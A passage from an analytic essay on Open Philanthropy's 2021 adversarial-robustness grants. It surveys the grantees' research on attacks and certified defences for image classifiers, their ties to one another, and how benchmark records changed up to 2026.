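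Open Philanthropy hoped for a "small nudge" from its gift to Boneh and Tramèr, which may partly explain why it funded a crowded field. A funder can influence what researchers in such a field do next, and support people who might later work on safety more directly. Two pieces of evidence support this reading. The fellowship page says that backing talented young researchers was among the best ways to improve the outcome of AI progress, and five of the grant descriptions use the word "early-career". The explanation fits the established professors less well, because they already had laboratories and research plans, and they received about half of the money.

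## Who was chosen, and what had they done before?

The twelve grantees were known for different kinds of work. Some had broken other people's defences or built tests for them, some had proved that certain attacks must fail, and a few had studied the mistakes models make without an attacker. Most knew one another's work well, and many had written papers together.

### Attacks and tests

David Wagner, a professor at UC Berkeley, was best known in this field for breaking a defence called defensive distillation, which trains two networks of the same design. The first learns from the usual labels, but divides its raw class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The second learns from those probabilities instead of the labels. The defence's designers hoped that training on these less extreme probabilities would remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie, and the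 success rate of existing attacks did fall from 95% to 0.5%.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the defence only made the raw scores larger, which happened to disable the usual attacks. After they shrank the scores and made two other minor changes, a standard attack produced the wrong label they had chosen on 96.4% of handwritten digits. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in the same month that the defence still withstood two older attacks. Both results can be true because the papers tested different attacks. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) presented three new attacks, each suited to a different measure of distance, all of which succeeded on 100% of images.

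Overly large scores came up again in the work of Matthias Hein, who holds an endowed chair in machine learning at the University of Tübingen. One of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the standard test he built with Francesco Croce, uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct label, and the denominator is the gap between the highest score and the third highest. If a model scores three labels 10, 6 and 2, and the first is correct, the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it at −0.5. The gradient of the standard loss, however, depends on how far the probability of the correct label falls short of 1, which is about 0.018 for the original scores and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the larger ones. A computer easily rounds the second figure to zero, even though multiplying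 the scores doesn't change the model's answer on any image. AutoAttack uses a variant of the new loss that targets up to nine wrong labels in turn.

AutoAttack's version of PGD adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, twice the permitted change, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. With the usual 100 steps, the first three checks come at steps 22, 41 and 57, so the search is broad at first and finer later.

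These settings are the same for every model, so nobody can make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly. Using four different attacks also matters because they can succeed on different images. For one defence that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy was 79.28% under the attack that looks for the smallest change, 32.34% under the one with the new loss, 20.44% under random search and 18.50% under all four combined. The defence's developers had reported 52.4%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it soon became the usual one. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to rank more than 120 defences.

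Wieland Brendel, who went on to lead a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, had shown how to attack a model without any gradients or scores. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which only needs the model's final answer:

1. Start from random noise that the model already labels differently from the original image.
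2. Take a random step sideways, staying at the same distance from the original.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the model still gets it wrong, and repeat.

The Boundary Attack adjusts its sideways steps so that about half of them leave the image misclassified. It doesn't use gradients, so hiding them doesn't protect a model. On a CIFAR-10 network, it found slightly smaller changes than three attacks that had full access to the model, including Carlini and Wagner's. One of the three, DeepFool, did better on all the ImageNet networks. Brendel and colleagues also used the Boundary Attack on two commercial systems for recognising brands and celebrities.

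Dawn Song, also a professor at Berkeley, had helped show that adversarial examples can work on physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov, Song and colleagues designed black and white stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They optimised one set of stickers over many photographs taken from different distances and angles, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. The stickers worked in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

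But the team had built its own classifier, which only had to label a sign already cropped from the picture. A self-driving car must also find the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was published in reply. Song and her co-authors shared their data with the critics and accepted that detectors were outside the scope of their paper, though they had since extended the attack to one detector, YOLO.

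### Proofs that attacks must fail

Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon worked on certified defences, including the randomized smoothing described above. An earlier method deals directly with the network's internal units. The most common kind of unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. When an attacker can change the image slightly, the set of outputs that many such units can produce together is too complicated to compute exactly.

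Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replaced this set with a larger but simpler one. They first calculated a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u for the input ẑ of each unit. If that range includes zero, the output z may then lie anywhere in a triangle:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - \ell)}{u - \ell}$$

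For a unit whose input can range from −1 to 1, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. The simpler set therefore contains every output a permitted attack could produce, plus some that none could. If no output in the set changes the label, no permitted attack can succeed. The extra outputs cause false alarms about some safe images. Wong and Kolter avoided most of the computation by bounding the worst case with a single modified backward pass through the network, which made the method fast enough to use during training. Their handwritten-digit classifier provably had less than 5.8% error when an attacker could change each pixel by a tenth of its range.

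Aditi Raghunathan had developed a rival certificate as a PhD student. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, bounded the worst case with semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation that computers can solve reliably. It only worked for networks with one hidden layer, and guaranteed at most 35% error on the same digits. For a fair comparison, Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same small design and gave it to Raghunathan's team:

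| Network | Error under PGD | Raghunathan's guarantee | Wong and Kolter's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan's | 15% | at most 35% | at most 99% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 22% | at most 93% | at most 26% |

Each certificate was nearly useless on a network trained for the other certificate, even though both networks were reasonably robust to PGD attacks. So a poor guarantee may only mean that the proof method doesn't suit the network. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang partly solved this in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), with a tighter method that gave meaningful guarantees for three networks that hadn't been trained to suit it.

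By early 2025, Kolter headed Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and sat on OpenAI's board, according to the university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Raghunathan is now a professor there too.

### Training methods, and what models learn

Aleksander Mądry was known in the field mainly for adversarial training with PGD. According to JPT's *Doing Machine Learning the Right Way*, he won a prize for his 2011 doctoral thesis on graph algorithms and only turned to deep learning shortly after joining MIT's faculty in 2015. He went to OpenAI in 2023, on leave from MIT.

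Cihang Xie, a professor at UC Santa Cruz, had made adversarial training work much better on large photographs. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019), he and his co-authors observed that small changes to an image cause a lot of noise in the network's internal calculations. They added components that smooth this noise and trained the network against PGD attacks on ImageNet. Under a ten-step attack, the network classified 55.7% of images correctly, compared with 27.9% for the previous best method. Xie's next well-known method, AdvProp, used adversarial examples to raise accuracy on ordinary images. It did this mainly by keeping separate internal statistics for normal and attacked images during training, because the two have different distributions.

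Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar, both PhD students of Mądry who later went to OpenAI, had asked why robust models tend to be less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) gives an artificial example in which the correct label is +1 or −1 and one strong clue matches it 95% of the time. The other 10,000 clues are weak. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average only 0.03 on the label's side of zero. Individually they are almost useless, but their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the mean is right about 99.9% of the time.

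Now let an attacker shift every clue by 0.06. The weak clues point just as firmly the wrong way, and the classifier is right about 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue keeps its 95% accuracy. The paper proves that no classifier can avoid this conflict. If p is the reliability of the strong clue and δ is a classifier's ordinary error rate, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

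With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The proof covers only this artificial problem, and real photographs may contain enough strong clues to avoid this trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which Tsipras, Santurkar and Mądry co-wrote with others, tested the idea of weak but useful clues on real images. The team altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly so that a normal network classified it as another class, chosen at random, and then gave it that wrong label. To a person, the photographs simply look mislabelled. But a new network trained only on them classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the class,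 though people don't notice or use them. This explains why adversarial examples often fool several models, since different networks can learn the same patterns. The result is also relevant to Open Philanthropy's concern that a system may learn a concept that only resembles the intended one.

### Mistakes on text and on new photographs

Robin Jia, who became a professor at the University of Southern California in 2021, had tested language systems rather than image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used a standard test in which a model reads a paragraph and answers a question about it. Jia and Liang added to each paragraph one sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about a quarterback in one championship, for example, they wrote about a different player in an invented championship. People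 were rarely misled, but the average score of sixteen published models dropped from 75% to 36%. Such an attack can change the text by any amount, as long as the correct answer stays the same.

Ludwig Schmidt had studied robustness without an attacker. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), he and his co-authors collected new test photographs, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, probably because these were slightly harder in ways the models couldn't handle. If the cause had been researchers tuning their models to the old test set over the years, the newest models should have lost most of their advantage over older ones, but they kept it. Schmidt has since moved from the University of Washington to Stanford.

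### Established groups?

The five professors, who had established groups, received 51% of the money from the 2021 grants, and people earlier in their careers received the rest. Without Mądry's grant, the professors' share would have been 33%.

The early-career researchers were at different stages. Xie, Jia and Schmidt were new professors starting their own laboratories, while Tsipras and Santurkar had just finished their PhDs and came to Stanford as postdocs. Three of the grants, including Raghunathan's, supported postdocs and made up 14% of the money. All of these researchers were already known in the field. Schmidt and Tsipras had helped to develop its main defence, and the early-career researchers had published nearly as much on robustness as some of the established professors. The field was so young that Mądry's best-known paper on it was less than four years old when he received his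 grant.

### Ties among the grantees

That paper had five authors. Three of them, Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras, became grantees, and their grants make up 46% of the total. Including Santurkar's grant raises the share to 53%. Mądry supervised the PhDs of Tsipras and Santurkar, while Schmidt had a different supervisor at MIT.

The other centre is Percy Liang at Stanford. Raghunathan and Jia were his PhD students, and Tsipras and Santurkar worked with him as postdocs. Six of the twelve grantees were Mądry and five people who had worked closely with him or Liang by the time of their grants or soon afterwards. These six received 60% of the money. Members of the two groups also wrote papers together. Raghunathan, Schmidt and Liang were on the team that produced the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison.

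Some of the grantees also had looser ties. Wagner and Song had published together on searching encrypted data in 2000. Brendel, Tsipras and Mądry wrote the 2019 guide to evaluating defences with Carlini and Ian Goodfellow, among others. Carlini and Goodfellow had also written a paper with Catherine Olsson, the main grant investigator, and Carlini had been Wagner's PhD student. Xie has the fewest obvious connections to the other grantees.

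Open Philanthropy already knew several of these people. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists Raghunathan as one of seven PhD students chosen from more than 180 applicants. She is the only grantee known to have received its funding in her own name before 2021. Others had connections through students or supervisors. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* lists Andrew Ilyas, a student of Mądry's and the first author of the "features" paper. Dan Hendrycks, whom Song co-supervised, won a fellowship in 2020. Jacob Steinhardt, Raghunathan's co-author on both certificates, received his Berkeley grant in December 2019, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*.

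Liang had the closest connection. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* describes a 2017 grant of $1,337,600 for his work with about three graduate students, and lists robustness against adversarial attacks among the likely topics. It does not name the students, so Jia may or may not have been one of them. Staff planned a detailed review with Liang every six months and informal conversations about once a month, so they would have had many chances to hear about his students.

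### A small field, or a network?

These ties may exist because the field had few leaders, who would inevitably know each other. The work described above supports this, since anyone listing the most influential robustness research in 2020 would probably have included adversarial training with PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attacks, AutoAttack and the first certificates. Half of the grantees had not worked closely with either Mądry or Liang. Raghunathan also won her fellowship in an open competition, so at least her first award did not depend only on a recommendation.

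Open Philanthropy may instead have found people through those it already knew. It acknowledged a similar bias in its fellowship reading list, where most topics over-represented papers by authors its staff had talked to. It had also collected research ideas from technical advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford. Later funding also fits this explanation. Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research* records an August 2022 grant for Chaowei Xiao, one of Song's co-authors on the road-sign paper.

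Choosing researchers through a network isn't necessarily a fault. One stated aim of Liang's 2017 grant was "building a pipeline for younger researchers", and Open Philanthropy said it would judge the grant partly by whether his students entered the field. Paying for Jia's and Raghunathan's next steps may therefore be a sign that the plan worked. But a funder who relies on a few trusted laboratories risks missing equally good people elsewhere and hearing less from researchers who disagree with them.

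Many prominent researchers are not among the twelve. Carlini and Goodfellow worked at companies, so university grants were not the obvious way to support them. But the list also omits Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel, who had developed defensive distillation and several early attacks, and Battista Biggio in Cagliari, who had been attacking machine learning systems since before the 2013 paper on deep networks. It omits Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard, who helped develop DeepFool, and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich, whose group was a leader in certification. Florian Tramèr is not on the list either, although Open Philanthropy had already supported his work at Stanford and praised it highly.

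These absences don't settle the question, because nobody outside the funder knows who applied, who was approached or who said no. The most useful evidence would be a list of the proposals Open Philanthropy considered and how each one reached the staff. If staff turned down well-qualified strangers in favour of people they knew, the list would support the network reading. If staff approached the leading researchers one by one and most of the missing names declined, the small-field reading would look much more plausible. A rougher test could use public data on the hundred or so most-cited university authors on robustness up to 2020, to check whether those with ties to Mądry, Liang or Olsson's former colleagues were more likely to receive a grant than equally cited authors without such ties. With only twelve grants, though, even a fairly strong preference might be hard to distinguish from chance.

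## Did the labs make image classifiers harder to fool?

By the field's usual measure, the labs did make image classifiers harder to fool, with the largest gain on ImageNet. In early 2021, the best ImageNet classifiers labelled about 38% of test images correctly when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 4/255. In 2024, Cihang Xie's group reached 71%, which still seems to be the record. On CIFAR-10, the record rose from 66% to 74%, but none of the twelve grantees worked on the models that set it. Grantees also helped build the field's main leaderboard and improved two kinds of robustness certificate.

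### RobustBench

Matthias Hein's group started RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, with researchers at EPFL and Princeton. The first version appeared a few months before Hein's grant. By the time *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) described the leaderboard, researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, but it was often unclear which defences worked and which only defeated the usual attacks.

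The organisers run AutoAttack on each model themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. AutoAttack runs its four attacks one after another, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Outsiders can also submit stronger attacks on a listed model. The leaderboard then shows the resulting lower figure next to AutoAttack's and ranks the model by it.

Croce and colleagues exclude from their benchmark classifiers whose gradients are zero, those that make random choices while classifying, and those that solve an optimisation problem for every image. These features often stop standard attacks without making a classifier harder to fool, and testing each one requires an attack designed for it. The rules also exclude some sound methods, including randomized smoothing, but they make the remaining scores much easier to compare.

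Even so, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One defence from 2021 added a new component to the leading CIFAR-10 model of the time, which had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. According to RobustBench, the combined model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a clear record. Adversarial images made for the original model then lowered the combined model's accuracy to 64.20%, so the new component had apparently made the model slightly less robust.

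The same problem affects the 75.28% that Bunzel lists as the highest CIFAR-10 score. That model uses MeanSparse, an extra step that flattens small variations in a network's internal values. An attack that replaces the gradient of this step with an approximation lowers the score to 73.10%. The same model without MeanSparse scores slightly higher, at 73.71%, so that is the CIFAR-10 record. A similar attack on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, lowered another MeanSparse model's score from 44.78% to 42.25%.

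### A test for weak evaluations

A researcher with an unusual defence often has to design the attack on it as well, and has little reason to make that attack a good one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to check whether such an attack is strong enough. Wieland Brendel's co-authors included Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini, both then at Google. Their idea was to plant an adversarial example in the model and see whether the attack finds it:

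1. Take a test image and make many random copies of it. Some copies stay well inside the permitted limit ε, and the others lie exactly on it.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network, stopping before the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the inner copies from those on the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
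4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the test image.

The test image is one of the inner copies, so every copy on the limit is now an adversarial example for it. A good attack should find one almost every time, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also run a random search with about the same number of tries. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test was too easy to tell us much about the attack.

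They applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. The remaining two had not been broken before, and they show what the test can catch:

- For one defence, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The code had a bug that let part of the network keep changing during the attack. With the bug fixed and 75 attack steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
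- The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but the original attack had ignored the detector. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector cut the robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Detectors need a second version of the test, because an attack that ignores the detector might pass the first by luck. In the second version, the attack must find an altered image that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail one of the two versions.

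Two bad evaluations also passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the researchers had set it to change the model's answer instead of making the answer wrong. When the model had misclassified an image to begin with, the attack sometimes corrected the answer. The planted-example test can't detect this mistake, because the modified network classifies every image correctly before the attack. In the other, the test was too easy; random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

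All thirteen defences were much weaker than their developers had reported. The result is therefore good evidence of how well the test catches bad evaluations, but little evidence of how common they are. The test missed two of the thirteen, so passing it is only a minimum requirement.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

Around 2021 several papers reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, the older standard for images. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, while a transformer cuts the picture into tiles and processes each one using information from all the others. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2021) argued that the comparisons were unfair because earlier studies had compared a transformer with 86 million parameters to a convolutional network with 25 million, and had trained the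 two in different ways.

The team chose a transformer with 22 million parameters and a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with 25 million. After 100 passes through ImageNet, their clean accuracies were 76.8% and 76.9%. Without adversarial training, both scored 0% under AutoAttack at the usual limit.

Adversarial training seemed to favour the transformer, which reached 35.50% against ResNet-50's 26.41%. Bai and colleagues then replaced ResNet-50's standard units, whose response has a sharp corner where the input is zero, with the smooth version that transformers normally use. ResNet-50's score rose to 35.51%. The change probably helped because the gradient jumps at the corner, and adversarial training depends on gradients to find good attacks.

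They found something similar for attacks that cover small parts of the image with textured patches. Without adversarial training, the transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. But the transformer had been trained on images with random distortions and with pieces of other images pasted in. Training ResNet-50 the same way raised its accuracy to 52.4%. So the supposed advantage of transformers against attacks came from design and training choices that either type of network can use.

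### Better training on ImageNet

Most research on adversarial training had used CIFAR-10, where images are tiny and experiments need little compute. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, looked for the best way to train on larger photographs. They used recent designs, including ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network. The table shows the results for a small ConvNeXt as they added changes one at a time.

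| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method, random starting point | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Start from a normally trained classifier | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| Add heavy distortion and mixing of training images | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| Train for 300 passes instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| Use three attack steps instead of two | 72.7% | 50.2% |

Adversarial training with heavy distortion had collapsed in earlier work, and it collapsed here too when the network started from random parameters. Xie's team had avoided the problem by increasing the distortion gradually over the first ten passes. Training the network normally before adversarial training made the gradual increase unnecessary, and it required no images beyond ImageNet's own.

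Singh and colleagues also changed the network's first layers. A standard ConvNeXt begins by cutting the image into separate blocks of four by four pixels, and they replaced this step with two layers of small overlapping filters. After 300 passes, the change raised robust accuracy by only about one point against the attacks used in training. Accuracy rose more against attacks not used in training, from 38.0% to 48.4% for ℓ2 attacks and from 14.9% to 24.5% for attacks that limit the sum of all the changes. This partly addresses a 2018 complaint by Justin Gilmer and his co-authors that defences did not carry over to new kinds of change, although all three kinds of attack still make small changes to pixels. It is not known why the new layers help so much.

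A larger ConvNeXt reached 56.3%. In the same year, a team that included none of the grantees did slightly better with a bigger transformer. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested many training choices and produced a model that reached 59.6%, the ImageNet record at the end of 2023.

### Training on a billion images

Adversarial training needs so much computation that researchers had mostly kept to small models and datasets. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues from Xie's laboratory made it practical for a billion images by splitting training into a long, computationally light stage and a short, intensive one.

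In the first stage, the model trains on shrunken images against a weak, one-step attack. Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter as many tiles for a transformer to process. The second stage lasts at most about a tenth as long and uses full-size images and a three-step attack. In a trial on ImageNet, training mostly on half-size images cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only 2.0 points.

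Images from the web usually have captions, not labels. The team therefore used a text model that turns each caption into a list of numbers, and trained the image model to produce a similar list for the matching picture. The attacker alters the picture to break this match, so the image model must learn to link even altered pictures to their captions. At test time, the names of the ImageNet classes replace the captions.

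The next table shows how size and data contributed. The scores are for a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Model | Training images | Computation (smallest = 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 3 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
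| Large | Extended ImageNet, 13 million | 3 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Huge | Extended ImageNet, 13 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Large | 400 million from the web | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion from the web | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With ImageNet alone, moving from the large model to the huge one more than tripled the computation and gained 0.2 points. Giving the large model ten times as many images gained 1.4 points without using more computation. The web data also let the large model beat a huge one that had used almost as much computation. More data evidently helped in its own right and made larger models worthwhile, but the last rows change several things at once, so the effects can't be separated.

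The final model had about a billion parameters and was 71.0% accurate under AutoAttack and 83.9% accurate on unaltered images. Training it took about 12 times as much computation as training the previous record holder. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about 250 times as much without the steps they took to reduce it. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, which they had not used in training, rose to 70.4%, about 14 points above the previous best for a model trained without them.

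### Recognising objects by their parts

David Wagner's group tried to make models robust by giving them more information about each image. In *Part-based models improve adversarial robustness* (2022), Chawin Sitawarin, Wagner and others built classifiers that first mark the parts of an object, such as a dog's head, legs and tail. A very small second network then identifies the object from the map of its parts. To fool the classifier, an attacker has to change the map enough that the second network identifies a different object. Training on labelled parts also makes the first network rely on shapes that people would use.

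*Feature Averaging* (2024), a theoretical paper on why normal training produces fragile models, cites this work as evidence that detailed labels improve robustness without more images or larger networks. If so, detailed labels would be an alternative to the approach of Xie's group, which needed enormous numbers of images and very large networks.

But training a part-based model requires somebody to outline the parts in every image. According to *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), researchers had tested these models only on small datasets that suited the method, because they lacked such labels for others. Marking the parts also adds many parameters to the model. A rival design, in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022), includes a step without usable gradients, so its measured robustness may be too high. Part-based models are probably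 the most original defence to come from the grantees' labs in these years, but they have had no visible effect on the field's records.

### Certificates from image generators

Zico Kolter had helped to develop randomized smoothing, whose guarantee is limited by the classifier's accuracy on noisy images. Most classifiers label such images poorly. An earlier method, denoised smoothing, cleaned each noisy copy before classifying it, but researchers had to train a special denoiser.

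In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Kolter and their co-authors used a ready-made diffusion model instead. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it gradually, so they are already very good denoisers. During its training, a diffusion model sees mixtures of the form

$$\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta$$

where x is a picture, η is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise takes over. Smoothing produces x plus noise of standard deviation σ. To make the two match, multiply the noisy copy by √α and choose α so that

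$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

For σ = 0.5 this gives α = 0.8. The diffusion model removes the noise in a single step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Smoothing works with any classifier, so the guarantee still holds when the denoiser and classifier are treated as a single classifier.

The combination beat every earlier certified defence for ℓ2 changes of up to 2 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, although nobody had trained either part to resist attacks. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) credits another researcher with first connecting diffusion models to smoothing, and the 2022 paper with showing how well the newest diffusion models work. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still uses the method to build the classifiers it certifies.

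The guarantees still cover only small changes to an image. If an attacker changes every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by the same amount, an ℓ2 distance of 2 allows a change of only about 1.3/255 per value, a third of the usual ImageNet limit. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.5 allows 2.3/255, compared with the usual 8/255.

### Certificates against patches

Aleksander Mądry's group worked on a different threat model, in which the attacker can change one small square of the image in any way. This resembles putting a sticker on a real object more closely than invisible changes to every pixel do.

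The certificate comes from hiding most of the image. The classifier sees only a narrow vertical strip, with everything else blank, and guesses the label. It repeats this for every position of the strip, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + b − 1 of the strips if each strip is b pixels wide. In the worst case, every strip it touches switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. No patch of that size can change the answer if

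$$\text{lead} > 2\,(m + b - 1)$$

Suppose there are 224 strip positions, each strip is 20 pixels wide, and the patch is 32 pixels wide. The patch can touch 51 strips, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 102 votes.

The method used to be slow and inaccurate, because convolutional networks had to process hundreds of mostly blank images. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) replaced these networks with transformers, which can skip the blank tiles. This made classification up to about 100 times faster than earlier smoothing methods, and only two to five times slower than an ordinary ResNet. Certified accuracy improved significantly, and the new models were about as accurate as ordinary ones on unaltered images.

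This defence is probably the closest to practical use of those described here, because it reduces accuracy only slightly and addresses an attack that someone could physically carry out. However, the proof assumes a single patch of limited size. Dawn Song and her co-authors had fooled a road-sign classifier with several separate stickers, which a certificate for one patch would not cover.

### The record since 2021

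The three-year grants ended between January and October 2024. The table gives the highest robust accuracy before, during and after that period, with the same model's clean accuracy. Each dataset has its own usual limit, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

| Date | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 clean | Gap (points) | ImageNet robust | ImageNet clean | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
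| Early 2021 | 65.9% | 91.1% | 25.2 | 38.1% | 68.8% | 30.7 |
| End of 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | 22.2 | 59.6% | 78.9% | 19.3 |
| October 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 20.0 | 71.0% | 83.9% | 12.9 |
| 2026 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 20.0 | 71.0% | 83.9% | 12.9 |

Dividing the gap by the clean accuracy gives the attack's success rate on images the model would otherwise classify correctly. This rate fell from 45% to 15% on ImageNet, but only from 28% to 21% on CIFAR-10.

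Bunzel gives a lower ImageNet record, 62.12%, because the leaderboard does not list the model from Xie's group. That figure belongs to another MeanSparse model and may be too high, judging by what happened on the CIFAR datasets. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's survey gets 91.0% of unaltered images right, about seven points more than Xie's.

The CIFAR-10 record came mainly from training on generated images. RobustBench lists several models with the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, so their results can be compared. In 2020 this design reached 57.1% using only CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. In 2021 it reached 64.2% with a million generated images and 66.1% with 100 million. In 2023 another team reached 70.7% with only 50 million, made by a better diffusion model. Without extra images, the same design reached only 57.6% with a new way of choosing attacks during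 training, published in 2022. The teams' training methods also differed in other ways, but hardly enough to explain such large gains.

The leading classifier, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), uses a larger network and 300 million generated images. It still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

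Grantees Aditi Raghunathan and Ludwig Schmidt had helped start this trend in 2019, when they and three others showed that training on extra photographs without human labels makes CIFAR-10 models more robust. Their collection became the usual source of additional data, and the leaders in early 2021 also used extra photographs. But that work came before the grants, and it was other researchers who moved on to generated images.

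On ImageNet the credit is more mixed. The rise from 38.1% to 59.6% came from newer network designs, longer training and better starting points. Hein's group worked out much of this, but Liu and colleagues did so independently and ended slightly ahead. Xie's group added the last 11.4 points in a single step by using more data and computation. Almost nobody had tried this before. Of the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey, 29 used no additional training data. Xie's group needed a new idea to make such training practical, but the attack and the defence were still essentially the ones Mądry and his co-authors had described in 2017.

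The CIFAR-10 record has stood since 2024, and it is unclear why. The newest model on the leaderboard is from that year, so researchers may have lost interest. There may also be less room for improvement than the remaining 26% error rate suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues observe that attacks on robust models can produce images that people also misread, even with plenty of time. If the altered picture no longer clearly shows a dog, a model that fails to answer "dog" hasn't really made a mistake.

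### Do robust models see what people see?

Open Philanthropy's fellowship staff had worried that models learn concepts that only resemble human ones. A model that resists small changes might have learned better concepts, or just how to resist those changes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, not including the one from Xie's group.

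They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. A person's choice matched that of most other participants about 86% of the time. The classifiers matched people's choices only 49% to 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

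This comparison is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one must disagree with the other, and their average agreement with people has to be 50%, however good they are. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgment than the others.

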